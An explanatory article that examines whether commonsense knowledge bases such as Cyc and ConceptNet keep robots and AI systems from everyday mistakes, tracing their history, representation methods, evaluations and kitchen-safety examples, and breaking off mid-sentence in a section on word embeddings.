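# Commonsense knowledge bases and whether they keep AI systems from everyday mistakes

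## What a commonsense knowledge base is and how it could guide behaviour

A commonsense knowledge base is a machine-readable collection of statements about the everyday world that most adults take for granted, such as that knives are sharp, milk goes off, and people mind when a stranger reads their diary. Researchers have been building these collections since 1984, when work started on Cyc, whose staff write the statements by hand in formal logic. Another well-known example is ConceptNet, a network of short statements drawn from volunteers and text. Part of the motive was that a machine with this knowledge might stop doing foolish or harmful things that adults avoid.

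A program can score well on a quiz about kitchens and still cause damage when it operates in one, so a better quiz score is not enough to show that a knowledge base prevents mistakes.

### Stated knowledge and absorbed knowledge

A knowledge base holds declarative knowledge, meaning separate statements that a person can read, check and edit. A trained neural network, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, stores its knowledge implicitly, across millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted during training. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* points out that ChatGPT's training text covered dinners, kitchens and recipes so thoroughly that the program can answer almost any question that might come up when a robot cooks a meal. But the model contains no separate statement about metal in microwaves that a person could find and correct.

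Common sense also differs from the contents of an encyclopedia, which records facts people look up, such as the melting point of tin or the date of a treaty. Hardly anyone looks up whether a wet floor is slippery, so hardly anyone writes it down, which makes common sense hard to collect. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* when they built a kitchen-safety knowledge base for a simulated household robot. They got 92 rules from about 40 safety documents, but had to write 13 more by hand to cover general common sense about objects and actions that such documents tend to leave out.

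Statements in these bases come in a few forms. The simplest is the triple, which links two things by a named relation: (knife, HasProperty, sharp). An axiom is a statement in formal logic from which a reasoning program can derive others. One of the axioms that Wu and colleagues use amounts to this:

UnsafeMicrowaveUsage = a Microwave that is in the state On and contains an object whose material is Metal

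A default rule holds unless something more specific overrides it. From "birds fly", a program may conclude that a robin can fly if it knows nothing else about the robin, but it must withdraw the same conclusion about a penguin. Most everyday knowledge works this way, unlike ordinary logical axioms, which allow no exceptions.

### The Advice Taker

The idea of guiding a program with statements is older than any of these knowledge bases. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would reason over sentences in formal logic and act on its conclusions. According to an MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky, the paper was presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, when the Advice Taker was still only a design.

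McCarthy started from the idea that people instruct computers mainly by giving orders, but instruct each other mainly by describing the situation and briefly saying what they want. Orders run faster, but listeners can combine descriptions with what they already know. Descriptions also depend much less on their sequence, and the speaker can give them without knowing much about the listener's current state. McCarthy wanted a program whose "behavior will be improvable merely by making statements to it".

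His worked example is a trip to the airport. The premises include that I am at my desk, that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, that one can walk around a home and drive around a county, and that I want to be at the airport. The program uses these premises to derive a chain of conclusions about what walking and driving would achieve. The chain ends with an instruction to walk from the desk to the car, and deriving that instruction triggers the action.

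McCarthy thought any intelligence would lie in the procedures that choose which premises to reason from, rather than in the deduction itself. In the discussion printed with the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with countless millions of facts would pick out the ones that matter. He also asked whether a taxi might be cheaper. McCarthy answered that his example was meant to help people think about the kind of reasoning involved, and that adding complexity would be easy once researchers had solved the conceptual difficulties at this small scale. The frame problem (how to state what an action leaves unchanged) and the qualification problem (how to list everything that might stop an action from working) are related puzzles that came later.

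### Two kitchen mistakes

Everyday misbehaviour is an action that harms or annoys people in an ordinary situation and that a sensible adult would avoid without being told.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, someone who means no harm asks a robot to heat the soup, without mentioning that it is in a metal pot. The robot's language model plans to put the pot in the microwave and switch it on, which risks a fire.

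In the other, someone tells a robot to switch on the microwave, and the cat has climbed inside. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, use a cruder version in which the order itself is to heat the cat. In their illustration, a model correctly refuses that order but, in a separate test of what switching on the microwave would do, fails to predict that the cat dies. The order to switch on the microwave is trickier because its wording is harmless and the danger lies in the scene. Son and colleagues found a similar split across the language models they tested, which mostly refused openly malicious orders but often failed to plan around hazards that the order did not mention, such as a live wire on the floor beside the kettle. Refusing would not solve those cases either, because the sensible response is to deal with the wire, or lift out the cat, and then continue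 with the task.

Avoiding the two mistakes also requires different knowledge. People would typically put a rule about metal in a microwave manual, but few would think to write one about cats. A program would have to infer that rule from more general statements: microwaves heat whatever is inside them, heat like that kills animals, and owners do not want their cats to die.

### Five routes from a base to behaviour

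A knowledge base on its own is a file, and somebody has to connect it to what a machine does.

The arrangement closest to McCarthy's is to give the statements to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. A planner needs each action's preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what will be true afterwards). *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) includes an entry of this kind, written by the language model GPT-4, for heating food with a microwave. The entry requires a closed door and food in a small dish. The paper notes that GPT-4 had wrongly put the food directly in the microwave as well as in the dish, and had left out the requirement that the appliance be a microwave. Even with those corrections, the entry would allow a metal dish, because no precondition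 concerns the dish's material.

A knowledge base can instead be used to block unsafe plans produced by another system. In *Safety Control of Service Robots with LLMs and Embodied Knowledge Graphs*, Qi, Kyebambo and colleagues (2024) have a language model break a spoken command into steps. Before the robot moves, their software turns the steps into queries against a database of triples covering the objects in the building, their positions and the safety guidelines. Yang, Raman and colleagues argue for explicit prohibitions of this kind in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, saying that robot builders have put considerable effort into the "dos" and comparatively little into the "don'ts".

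When the planner is a language model, the simplest option is to retrieve relevant statements and add them to the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers. A model supplied with statements this way is called knowledge-augmented. Wu and colleagues tested a version without retrieval, translating their entire knowledge base into English sentences and adding all of them to the prompt. Language models have already absorbed a lot about kitchens, but *ConceptBot* (2025), which joins a language model to knowledge graphs, argues that they still produce unworkable plans because they lack commonsense knowledge.

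The remaining two routes act earlier, while the system is learning. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and a designer can reduce that reward whenever the knowledge base marks an action as harmful. Designers can also turn statements from the knowledge base into training examples. *SafeAgent* (2025) suggests what such training might achieve, though its examples come from a risk simulator rather than a knowledge base. When asked to heat eggs in a microwave, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 both turned the microwave on. After the extra training, Llama stopped to check with the user.

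A planner or a veto applies a commonsense statement at the moment of action, and an engineer who finds a mistake in the statement can edit it. A statement in a prompt stays readable, but nothing forces the model to comply with it. Once a statement has been used as a reward or as training data, it becomes implicit knowledge and loses most of the advantages of a written base.

### Five conditions, and the metal pot again

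For a stored fact to prevent a mistake, five things have to go right:

1. The fact is in the base.
2. The system retrieves it when it matters.
3. The fact matches the scene, so that its terms connect to what the system has perceived or been told.
4. The system draws the right inference from it.
5. Whatever controls the action obeys the conclusion.

Wu and colleagues publish a full trace of their system's reasoning about a robot trying to heat a metal pot. The system relies on two statements in its knowledge base, the axiom about microwaves and the claim that all pots are metal. The description of the scene lists a pot but not its material, so the axiom would never apply without the second statement. That statement is false, since glass and ceramic pots exist. It should be a default rule, because as a strict axiom it could make the system veto a harmless glass pot. Gaps in a knowledge base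 are just as easy to find. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has a robot choose among a plastic, a ceramic and a melamine plate for warming food. A base whose only microwave rule concerns metal would not rule out the melamine plate, which does not belong in a microwave.

Retrieval, which worried Bar-Hillel, is hardly a problem at this scale. The complete base has 114 axioms, and a reasoning program runs through them at every step of the plan, taking one to two seconds each time. With millions of statements, the program would have to select which ones to use.

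Facts have to be matched to the physical scene, which researchers call grounding. For instance, something has to label the object on the counter as a pot. In another *Introspective Planning* example, the order is to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, so the rule about metal is useless until the system has worked out which bowl is which. For their main experiments, Wu and colleagues had a person correct the scene descriptions. Their automatic pipeline was 76.3% accurate on 30 simulated scenes.

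Inference comes next. The robot's plan has seven steps, and the first six (finding the microwave, picking up the pot, opening the door and so on) violate nothing. The seventh turns the microwave on. The reasoning program combines the facts that the microwave is on and the pot is inside it with the general fact that pots are metal, and classifies the situation as unsafe. Inference can fail even when perception is correct. In a case from *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.1, a language model that can also process video, monitored a robot putting a sealed plastic container into a microwave. It described the scene correctly but did not infer that a sealed container can burst when heated, and it rated each stretch of video safe on grounds such as the absence of collisions.

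The last condition is that the system follows the rule. In the soup example, the language model receives a report that the microwave is on and contains metal, and its revised plan pours the soup into a glass bowl first. Nothing forces a model to make such a revision when the rule is only in its prompt. *SENTINEL* (2025) describes a test on a real robot arm in which the order was to heat corn and leave no metal in the microwave, which already had a can inside. Including the rule in the order meets the first two conditions, but the planner still has to identify the can as metal, work out that it must come out before the corn goes in, and include that step in the plan.

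Some arithmetic shows why this chain is hard to make reliable. The figures are an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose each condition holds 95% of the time, independently of the others. All five then hold together with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

so the stored fact fails to do its job nearly one time in four. To get the whole chain up to 95%, each link would have to hold about 99% of the time. Independence is a convenient assumption and probably wrong, since a cluttered kitchen may upset several links at once. It does not rescue the result, though. With five links at 95%, the joint figure must lie between 75%, if the failures never coincide, and 95%, if they always do. A broken chain also does not always end in a fire, because the model's implicit knowledge, or plain luck, may still prevent the mistake. The 77% is the share of occasions on which the written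 fact can take the credit.

### What different kinds of evidence can test

Theoretical arguments can show that a method must run into some difficulty, or that it could work in principle, but not how often a robot will make mistakes.

An audit tests the contents of a knowledge base. Auditors judge whether each statement in a sample is true, or they measure coverage, which is the share of situations on a list for which the base has something relevant. When experts checked the 124 rules that a language model had drafted from safety documents for Wu and colleagues, they rejected 32. That result is useful for judging the drafts, but it bears on only the first of the five conditions.

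Experiments test an effect in a chosen setting, ideally by running the same system with and without the knowledge, and their results depend heavily on that setting. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) presents household hazards in two ways, as a question about whether the scene contains a hazard and as a task in which the robot has to remove the hazard before getting on with its job. Only the second tests behaviour, and only in a simulator. Son and colleagues note that their symbolic tests leave out sensor noise. The simulator that Wu and colleagues used has no pets or children in it, so a perfect score there would not show how a robot behaves around them. Experiments are better at exposing failures than at ruling them out. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports controlled tests in which every model approved at least one command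 that could cause serious harm. This shows a weakness, but not how often a robot in someone's home would act on it.

Only field data can show how a knowledge base affects the behaviour of deployed systems. These data record what working systems did around ordinary people, over enough hours to catch rare accidents. Good field data are hard to get. An incident report means little without the number of uneventful hours behind it, and a mistake that the knowledge base prevented may leave no record. Even a record without accidents needs a comparison with a similar system that lacks the knowledge base, because a cautious language model, a slow robot arm or an owner who always checks inside the microwave may have prevented the accidents instead.

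## Cyc, common sense written by hand in logic

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an industry research consortium in Texas. He liked to tell a story about an expert system, a program built from specialists' rules, that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had reported reddish spots. Lenat thought that such programs lacked the background knowledge people bring to any subject, and that somebody would have to write it down. In 1995 the project moved into its own company, Cycorp.

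The team first planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles, but soon decided that it would be more useful to encode what the articles left out. Lenat (1995) gives examples in *CYC*: nobody eats while asleep, a person's nose is normally visible but their heart is not, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. Saying such things to another adult would confuse or insult them. An early test was a pair of sentences, "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." A program that understood them would need to represent death, time, war and why a general might grieve for his enemy.

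### The language

Cyc's statements, called assertions, are written in a logical language named CycL. Its vocabulary consists of constants, which have the prefix #$. Some constants stand for individuals, such as #$France, and others for collections, such as #$Tree-ThePlant, which contains all trees. The relation #$isa places an individual in a collection, and #$genls places one collection inside a larger one. Functions build new terms from existing ones, so the staff can refer to liquid nitrogen by applying a "liquid form" function to nitrogen instead of adding a new constant.

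CycL can express much more than triples can. One of Lenat's examples, that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, relates three things at once. Others describe what one party believes another wanted. CycL also allows statements about other statements, such as that people find exceptions to the rule about noses more often than to the rule about hearts.

A relation #$Give with three slots can record that John gave Mary a book, but not that he did so last August in the library. Cyc's staff therefore represent each event as an individual with its own name. Separate assertions identify the sender, the receiver and the object, and anyone can add the date or place later. A record of a robot heating soup would need the same flexibility, since the dangerous detail might be the pot, the lid or a child standing nearby.

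### One inference, step by step

In *Cyc*, a long critical history of the project, Liu (2025) illustrates CycL with the classic example of Socrates's mortality. The same kind of reasoning would connect a particular saucepan to a general fact about metal.

The first assertion puts Socrates in a collection:

`(#$isa #$Socrates #$MaleHuman)`

The second puts that collection inside a larger one:

`(#$genls #$MaleHuman #$Human)`

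Together they imply that Socrates is a human. Next comes a rule, in which ?X can stand for anything:

`(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$Human) (#$Mortal ?X))`

Replacing ?X with Socrates gives the conclusion that Socrates is mortal. By another rule, there exists for every mortal thing a death event with that thing as its subject, so Cyc can also conclude that Socrates dies at some point. The phrase "there exists" does little to establish when he dies, so Cyc replaces it with a function, which in this example would be #$DateOfDeath. The program can then refer to the date of Socrates' death, and reason about it, before anyone has supplied the year.

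The program can run these steps forwards from the facts or backwards from a question. Working backwards, it looks for a rule that would answer the question and then tries to show that the rule's conditions hold. Either way, it can print the chain of assertions it used, so a person can find any faulty ones.

Some of Cyc's mistakes come from missing assertions. Early in the project, Cyc inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. The staff had entered the true assertion that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but had not thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape.

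### Contexts and exceptions

Even the assertion about noses fails in the dark, and the one about hearts fails during heart surgery. Cyc handles this by putting each assertion into a context, which its builders call a microtheory. "Socrates is alive" is true in the context of 450 BC but not 1995, and conversation does not require eye contact in the context of driving. Lenat describes contexts for weddings, camping trips and supermarkets, and says the system could even accommodate a fictional world with vampires.

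Within each microtheory, assertions that allow no exceptions must not contradict each other, but they can do so across the knowledge base as a whole. In ordinary logic, a program can prove anything from a single contradiction, so without these partitions, two of Cyc's authors could spoil every answer by writing assertions that contradict each other. Lenat compares the microtheories to the plates in a suit of armour, each small and rigid but joined into something flexible. When Cyc moves an assertion from one microtheory to another, it has to carry along any assumptions that the two do not share.

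By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some nested 50 levels deep, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to decide where a new assertion belonged. A household robot would have much less time to work out which microtheories described the room it was in before it could rely on them.

Within a context, most assertions are default rules, such as "birds fly". An assertion can be true by default, true without exception, false by default, false without exception, or undefined. Cyc's builders originally also gave each assertion a numerical certainty. They stopped because, as Lenat explains, people end up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule slightly outrank another, and nobody can manage that across hundreds of thousands of rules written by dozens of authors. Cyc now collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them, sometimes using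 assertions that one thing is more likely than another.

Defaults also reduce the number of rules people have to write. Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995. Its developers wrote one rule that makes any two professions roughly independent unless one is a specialised form of the other, plus about a thousand rules that place each profession in the hierarchy. This saved them from entering a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

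### The reasoning modules

Cyc's designers separate what an assertion means from how a program reasons with it. People read and write assertions in CycL, at what the designers call the epistemological level. Software then translates each assertion into one or more forms at the heuristic level, where specialised modules can reason with it quickly. One module might handle only mutually exclusive categories, which requires only a few shortcuts. For example, if nothing can be both an A and a B, then nothing can be both a particular kind of A and a B.

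Stephen Wolfram, who founded the company behind Mathematica, thinks Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. This is close to Bar-Hillel's question about finding the relevant facts. Cyc's staff responded by adding modules, from two in 1986 to about 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The modules share a workspace, where each one checks for problems it can handle and posts its results for the others. When Cyc could not solve a problem in time, the staff asked a human expert how they had solved it and wrote the expert's shortcut into the system.

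Cyc also had a general reasoner for problems that none of its specialist reasoners could solve. By 2007 the team had noticed that Cyc ran faster without it, and in 2010 they turned it off. As early as 1995, Lenat acknowledged that the project had given up completeness, the guarantee of finding every conclusion that follows from the assertions, in exchange for speed and a richer language. That trade may be sensible in a program that answers questions, but if a program that checks a robot's plans finds no hazard, the plan may still be unsafe, even if the knowledge base contains every relevant fact.

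### Size and cost

| Version and date | Terms | Assertions | Cumulative effort and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, 1994–95 | about 100,000 | about 1 million | 100 person-years |
| Cyc, 2002 | | | 600 person-years, $60 million |
| OpenCyc 4.0, 2012 | 239,000 | about 2 million | |
| ResearchCyc, 2016 | 500,000 | 5 million | |
| Cyc, 2017 | about 1.5 million | about 24.5 million | |
| Cyc, Liu's 2025 estimate | | about 30 million | 2,000 person-years, $200 million |

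The first row is from Lenat, and the figures for the two public versions are from *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016). Liu's totals work out to nearly seven dollars and, assuming a 2,000-hour working year, eight minutes of work per assertion. Cyc's builders once estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes to write, including questioning experts and debugging. Presumably, then, most of the 30 million assertions are much simpler than rules.

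The number of facts Cyc was supposed to need kept rising. Lenat wrote that the original aim was to enter a million axioms by hand, which he called priming the pump, after which the system would begin to learn by reading in the mid-1990s. By 1991 he put the break-even point at around 10 million facts and expected to reach it in 1994 or 1995. Ten years later he hoped internet volunteers would bring Cyc to 100 million by 2007, roughly the number he thought a typical person knows.

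In 2015, when Cyc held about 15 million assertions, Lenat said that the pump was 95% primed. He spoke of Cyc's "doneness" in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), which describes plans for a personal assistant that would use Cyc's general knowledge to avoid foolish misunderstandings. But Cyc never became able to read freely by itself, and in 2023 its staff were still checking every axiom by hand before adding it.

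These revisions matter because coverage was the whole case for building Cyc. If Cyc's founder could be off by a factor of a hundred about how much common sense would be enough, a large number of assertions is weak evidence that the knowledge base contains the one needed in a particular kitchen. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the 30 million assertions concern everyday life rather than heart surgery or terrorism, two subjects on which Cycorp had contracts.

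### OpenCyc and ResearchCyc

Cycorp released two partial versions. One of them, OpenCyc, was free for anyone to use. Its first release, in 2002, had 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts, and its last, version 4.0, came out in 2012. Davis describes its contents as mostly taxonomic, meaning they mainly place things in categories. A program could use a taxonomy to look up that a saucepan is a kind of cookware, but not what happens to a saucepan in a microwave.

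In 2006, Cycorp began licensing ResearchCyc to researchers. It included more knowledge about how things relate to one another, along with a large English dictionary and tools for translating between English and CycL.

Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in early 2017, saying that the fragment had diverged from the full system and that people were mistaking it for Cyc. Liu suspects a commercial motive, because Cycorp took down most of its public documentation at about the time it turned to selling Cyc to businesses. Cycorp also stopped distributing ResearchCyc in about 2019, so anyone who wants to check the full knowledge base needs the company's cooperation.

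### Two outside tests

In the late 1990s Cycorp took part in High Performance Knowledge Bases, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998) describes the programme, in which DARPA wanted more than 15 contractors to assemble large knowledge bases from reusable parts. DARPA evaluated their technologies on two challenge problems, crisis management and reasoning about a battlefield. Cohen and colleagues warn that the central aim, a library of components that engineers could select, combine and adapt, was not immediately achievable and would need more basic research.

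One exercise was meant to test the claim that engineers could now build large knowledge bases quickly. Four organisations built systems to plan how a military convoy should get past an obstacle such as a blown bridge or a minefield. The organisers then set further problems in the same domain, and the teams had to modify their systems quickly. Speed matters for Cyc because an engineer who finds a gap will want to fill it the same day. But everyday mistakes tend to come from situations nobody prepared for, and the convoy teams knew their subject in advance and wrote knowledge for it.

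Project Halo was a chemistry exam for computer systems, and Cycorp entered it. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, Vulcan, set it up to assess the state of knowledge-based technology, as a step towards a tutoring program that Allen called a Digital Aristotle. The questions varied widely in type, and the examiners marked each system's explanations as well as its answers. A hand-written knowledge base should do well on explanations, since it can show the assertions behind an answer. Another team reported that its system had matched human performance on both answers and explanations.

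That result supports reasoning from written statements, but not Cyc's decision to aim for breadth. Unlike common sense, an exam syllabus covers a small, orderly part of human knowledge, and textbooks state nearly all of it outright. A chemistry question is also already in words, so the system never has to notice for itself that something in front of it is dangerous.

### Davis's proposal for an evaluation

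Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and a longtime researcher in commonsense reasoning, found the lack of evidence frustrating. In his 2016 note, he reports that the AI community generally regards Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that even specialists in knowledge representation tend to agree. Very few people outside the project used Cyc, and researchers who wanted real-world knowledge turned instead to Wikipedia, the dictionary-like database WordNet or ConceptNet. Davis thought this extraordinary and compared it to mathematicians having Mathematica but trying to extract algebra from Wikipedia articles.

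He did not conclude that Cyc was useless. Its customers had been paying for 30 years and were presumably satisfied, but hardly anyone else knew what they were getting. He suggested that Cycorp publish a proper account of what the base contained, a detailed description of at least one domain it handled well, and a good number of worked examples. Few examples had been published, and most involved little more than looking up categories and checking that the things in a sentence were of the right type.

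Davis also wanted variants of each example, to show why Cyc did not follow a wrong line of reasoning. The system must have enough rules and also avoid pursuing irrelevant ones, which Davis thought was probably harder.

For the outside evaluation, Davis proposed collecting everyday inferences and checking whether Cyc contains the knowledge each one requires. If it does, the evaluators would check whether the program can draw the inference and, if it can't, whether its reasoning is too weak, takes too long, or reaches a wrong answer instead. If the knowledge is missing, they would estimate how much work it would take to add it without damaging other answers. This would distinguish missing knowledge from failed inference, which a simple test score would not do. Davis guessed that the evaluation would take four or five experts several months each, spread over a couple of years.

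Because people wrote Cyc by hand, he presumed that nearly all of its assertions were true, apart from some trouble where authors had used the same symbol in slightly different senses. He worried much more about coverage than about accuracy, partly because nobody has a representative sample of common sense to measure coverage against. His presumption about accuracy is reasonable but untested, and even a true assertion can lead to a silly conclusion when a neighbouring one is missing, as happened with the melted statue.

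### Two verdicts

Nearly a decade after Davis's note, Liu found no results for Cyc on any public benchmark. His essay, which *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) helped circulate, concludes that the project has failed. Lenat had promised a machine that would teach itself by reading and then by running experiments, and after forty years there was no sign of one. Liu also argues that the known commercial uses of Cyc are ordinary expert systems and database tools, much like those IBM or Oracle sell, and that nothing suggests its common sense gave it an advantage.

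Liu quotes former employees who said in an online discussion that much of Cyc's output on customers' projects came from algorithms that programmers had written specifically for those projects. The comments are anonymous, and Liu calls them unverified. If they are accurate, even a successful Cyc product would be weak evidence that the knowledge base is valuable.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is kinder to Cyc in a tribute published shortly after Lenat's death in 2023. He calls it a groundbreaking experiment "that never fully gelled", rather than a success or a failure. He notes that very few AI companies have lasted as long as Cycorp, and argues that machines still need some way to represent common sense and reason about it, even if the solution looks quite different. He also quotes Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose research group has used Cyc's representations for decades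 and who considers Cyc the most expressive knowledge base there is. Marcus was not a neutral judge, because he had spent much of the previous year writing with Lenat, including a last paper about what language models might learn from Cyc.

Liu and Marcus disagree more about the standard for judging Cyc than about the facts. Liu is plainly right if the standard is Lenat's own forecasts. Marcus has a good case that the project showed how much of everyday thought formal logic can express, which is a real achievement but a much smaller one than Lenat had in mind.

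Neither verdict rests on a case in which Cyc stopped a machine from doing something foolish in the physical world. The closest example is a prototype that Lenat described in 1995. It searched company databases for violations of common sense, and could flag an employee whose hiring date came before their birth or who was listed as their own emergency contact. The prototype did apply common sense to everyday mistakes, but the records already used definite fields and dates, so it didn't have to recognise a physical object such as a cat.

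In 2014 Lenat warned that letting robots without common sense cook meals and look after children would be like hiring dogs and cats for an important job. But Cycorp went into business software. By 2022 it could support itself entirely on contracts with private companies, and in 2025 it was still advertising Cyc as an alternative or a complement to neural networks. Liu wrote to ask how large the knowledge base was, who was running the company, and whether it had tried Cyc on standard reasoning tests, but got no reply. As of 2026, the latest version of Cyc on public record is 6.1, from November 2017.

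## ConceptNet and other bases built from volunteers and text

In 1999, while Cycorp's staff were writing common sense in formal logic, a group at the MIT Media Lab began Open Mind Common Sense, a project that asked the public to write it in English. Its website opened the following year. By the time the project ended in 2016, more than 15,000 contributors had supplied over a million English statements, such as "a coat is used for keeping warm".

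One early aim was better web search. Someone who types "my cat is sick" probably needs a vet, and a search engine with some common sense would look for one nearby. The example comes from *ConceptNet in Context* (Speer, 2020), a talk by Robyn Speer, who led the later development of ConceptNet. Speer also explains that the project used ordinary language so that people without training could read the statements and add their own.

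### From sentences to a network

ConceptNet started as a machine-readable version of those sentences. Visitors to the website completed templates such as "A knife is used for ..." and "The effect of eating food is ...". Each template corresponded to a relation, so software could turn "A knife is used for slicing" into the triple (knife, UsedFor, slicing). By 2004, about 14,000 people had written 700,000 sentences, from which the software extracted 1.6 million triples (Liu and Singh, *ConceptNet*, 2004).

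About 1.25 million of these were generic links, which record only that two ideas go together. The other 350,000 or so had a more definite meaning, such as a use, a place or an effect. Liu and Singh included the generic links deliberately because they were building a tool for reading text, and loose associations help a program guess what a text is about. In their example, a program that looks for emotional words can classify "I had an awful day" as negative but cannot classify "I got fired today". It is more likely to succeed if it can follow links from being fired to having no money, and from money to food and shelter.

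Association is a much weaker guide to action. Knives go together with kitchens, and also with murders.

### Relations, sources and weights

*ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes the version of ConceptNet whose size people usually quote, about 8 million nodes and 21 million edges. A node is a word or phrase, and an edge is a labelled link between two nodes, so each edge is a triple. Version 5.5 has 36 core relations. Some describe the world, such as AtLocation, MadeOf, CapableOf, Causes and HasPrerequisite, and others describe language, such as Synonym, DerivedFrom and FormOf, which links "driving" to "drive".

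The volunteers' sentences are now a small part of ConceptNet. It also draws on WordNet, a Japanese dictionary, facts from Wikipedia's information boxes, the hierarchy of categories from OpenCyc, and online games that collect common knowledge from their players. By far the largest source is Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, which supplies 18.1 million edges, or about 86% of the total. Most of ConceptNet is therefore information about words in dozens of languages, so its size is a poor measure of how well it covers everyday settings such as kitchens.

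In *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*, Shen and Kejriwal (2020) sampled 4 million triples from ConceptNet 5.7. More than a million used RelatedTo, the vaguest relation. Only 2,146 recorded what something is capable of, and 869 recorded what might obstruct an action. They also found that version 5.7 has 0.83 distinct entities for every triple. Each triple links two entities, so the average entity appears in only about 2.4 triples.

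Each edge also has a weight. When a user asked about the weights on the project's forum (*Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?*, Liu, 2015), Speer replied that a statement's weight is the sum of the weights from all the sources that support it, and that the code for importing each source sets its values ad hoc. Another user later found that volunteers' statements and those from OpenCyc both started at 1.0, while one of the games had produced 4,875 different values between 0.1 and 15.4.

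A high weight therefore means that a statement has a lot of support, but the weight is not the probability that the statement is true. ConceptNet's *Edge list* for one volunteer includes "leather is a material", which seven people entered and which has a weight of 4.9. The same volunteer's claims that fixing a computer involves breaking the computer and that a property of a gate is "a jar" (presumably a pun) each have a weight of 1.0. A program could discard everything with a weight of 1.0 or less, but it would lose many true statements that only one person entered.

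### What ConceptNet holds about a knife

The knife is an unusually well-covered object. ConceptNet's entry for it includes the following, in the volunteers' own spelling:

| Heading | Some of the entries |
|---|---|
| is used for | stabbing, butter, cutting food, carving wood, killing, attaching to a rifle |
| is capable of | spread butter, cut most things, hurt a dog, cut vegetables or fingers |
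| location | the kitchen, a drawer, a knife block, your back, your ex husbands back, a war |
| properties | dangerous, dull, important for making food, very useful to cut meat |
| can be | found in a kitchen, sharp, used as a weapon |
| is a type of | tool, weapon, a speciality of Thiers in France |

ConceptNet lists both a drawer and an ex-husband's back as locations for a knife. A person can easily tell which entry is a joke, but a robot putting a knife away must also be able to tell, or it will treat both as places to store it. ConceptNet lists "dull" as a property of a knife but puts "sharp" under "can be", so a program that retrieves only properties would find "dull" and miss "sharp". A separate entry for the plural, "knives", includes warnings that they can "cut your fingers" and "hurt you".

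The entry includes safety facts, such as that a knife is dangerous and can cut fingers. But none of the entries displayed covers how to hand someone a knife or the need to keep it away from a toddler. A program would have to infer these from the general facts, which would be harder with triples than with Cyc's axioms.

### What phrases leave out

A triple of phrases such as (pot, MadeOf, metal) doesn't specify whether all pots, most pots or a few are metal. This omission avoids the false axiom about pots in Wu and colleagues' kitchen base, but it gives a safety checker no clear reason to stop a robot from microwaving a particular pot.

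Triples also lack context, since ConceptNet has nothing like Cyc's microtheories. Its HasContext relation records only the subject or dialect in which people use a word. Wiktionary can define a slur and label it offensive, but ConceptNet reduced the definition to a link between two words, according to the release notes for ConceptNet 5.8. Somebody who looked up an ordinary word could therefore find a list of hateful synonyms. Version 5.8 uses Wiktionary's labels to exclude many of these links. Speer checked the English results by hand, though not all of them, and could not do the same for other languages.

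Removing the links made no significant difference to ConceptNet's scores on language benchmarks, so those benchmarks had not helped to detect content that would have embarrassed anyone who used it in a product.

Exceptions are a problem because nearly every statement is a default rule with no mechanism for overriding it. Liu and Singh accept that falling off a bicycle only usually leads to getting hurt, and that someone might be happy to be fired from a job they dislike. But nothing links the exception to the rule, so a program that finds both needs its own way to choose between them.

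ConceptNet also has very few negative statements to supply the exceptions. Shen and Kejriwal's 4 million triples included 72 about what something cannot do and 44 about properties it lacks. Some other negatives are hidden inside phrases, as in one volunteer's entry (spiders, IsA, not insects). This is true when read as English, but a program could easily take it to mean that spiders belong to a category called "not insects". ConceptNet therefore gives a household robot few of the "don'ts" that Yang and colleagues wanted.

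ConceptNet also doesn't always separate the senses of a word. In version 5.5, the metal and the verb in "lead the way" can share the node "lead". The entry for "knife" lists "tongue" as a synonym, which works only for a long, thin shape like a tongue of flame. Version 5.7 began to label senses when the original source distinguishes them, as WordNet does, but Speer noted that a lot of the data still consisted of ambiguous words. The ambiguity has a practical advantage, because people's requests are ambiguous too. To use Cyc on a sentence, a program must first translate it into CycL and settle the meaning of every word, whereas it can look up the words in ConceptNet as they are.

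Combinations of facts are even harder to represent. The microwave rule combines three conditions: the object is metal, it is inside the microwave, and the power is on. Someone could compress the rule into a triple such as (put metal in microwave, Causes, fire). But the program would still have to recognise that microwaving soup in a steel pot is an instance of "put metal in microwave", and the triple doesn't help it do so.

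### Turning the network into word vectors

One prominent use of ConceptNet discards still more of its structure. Speer and colleagues used it to improve word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. Such embeddings usually come from text alone. A technique called retrofitting adjusts them by minimising this quantity:

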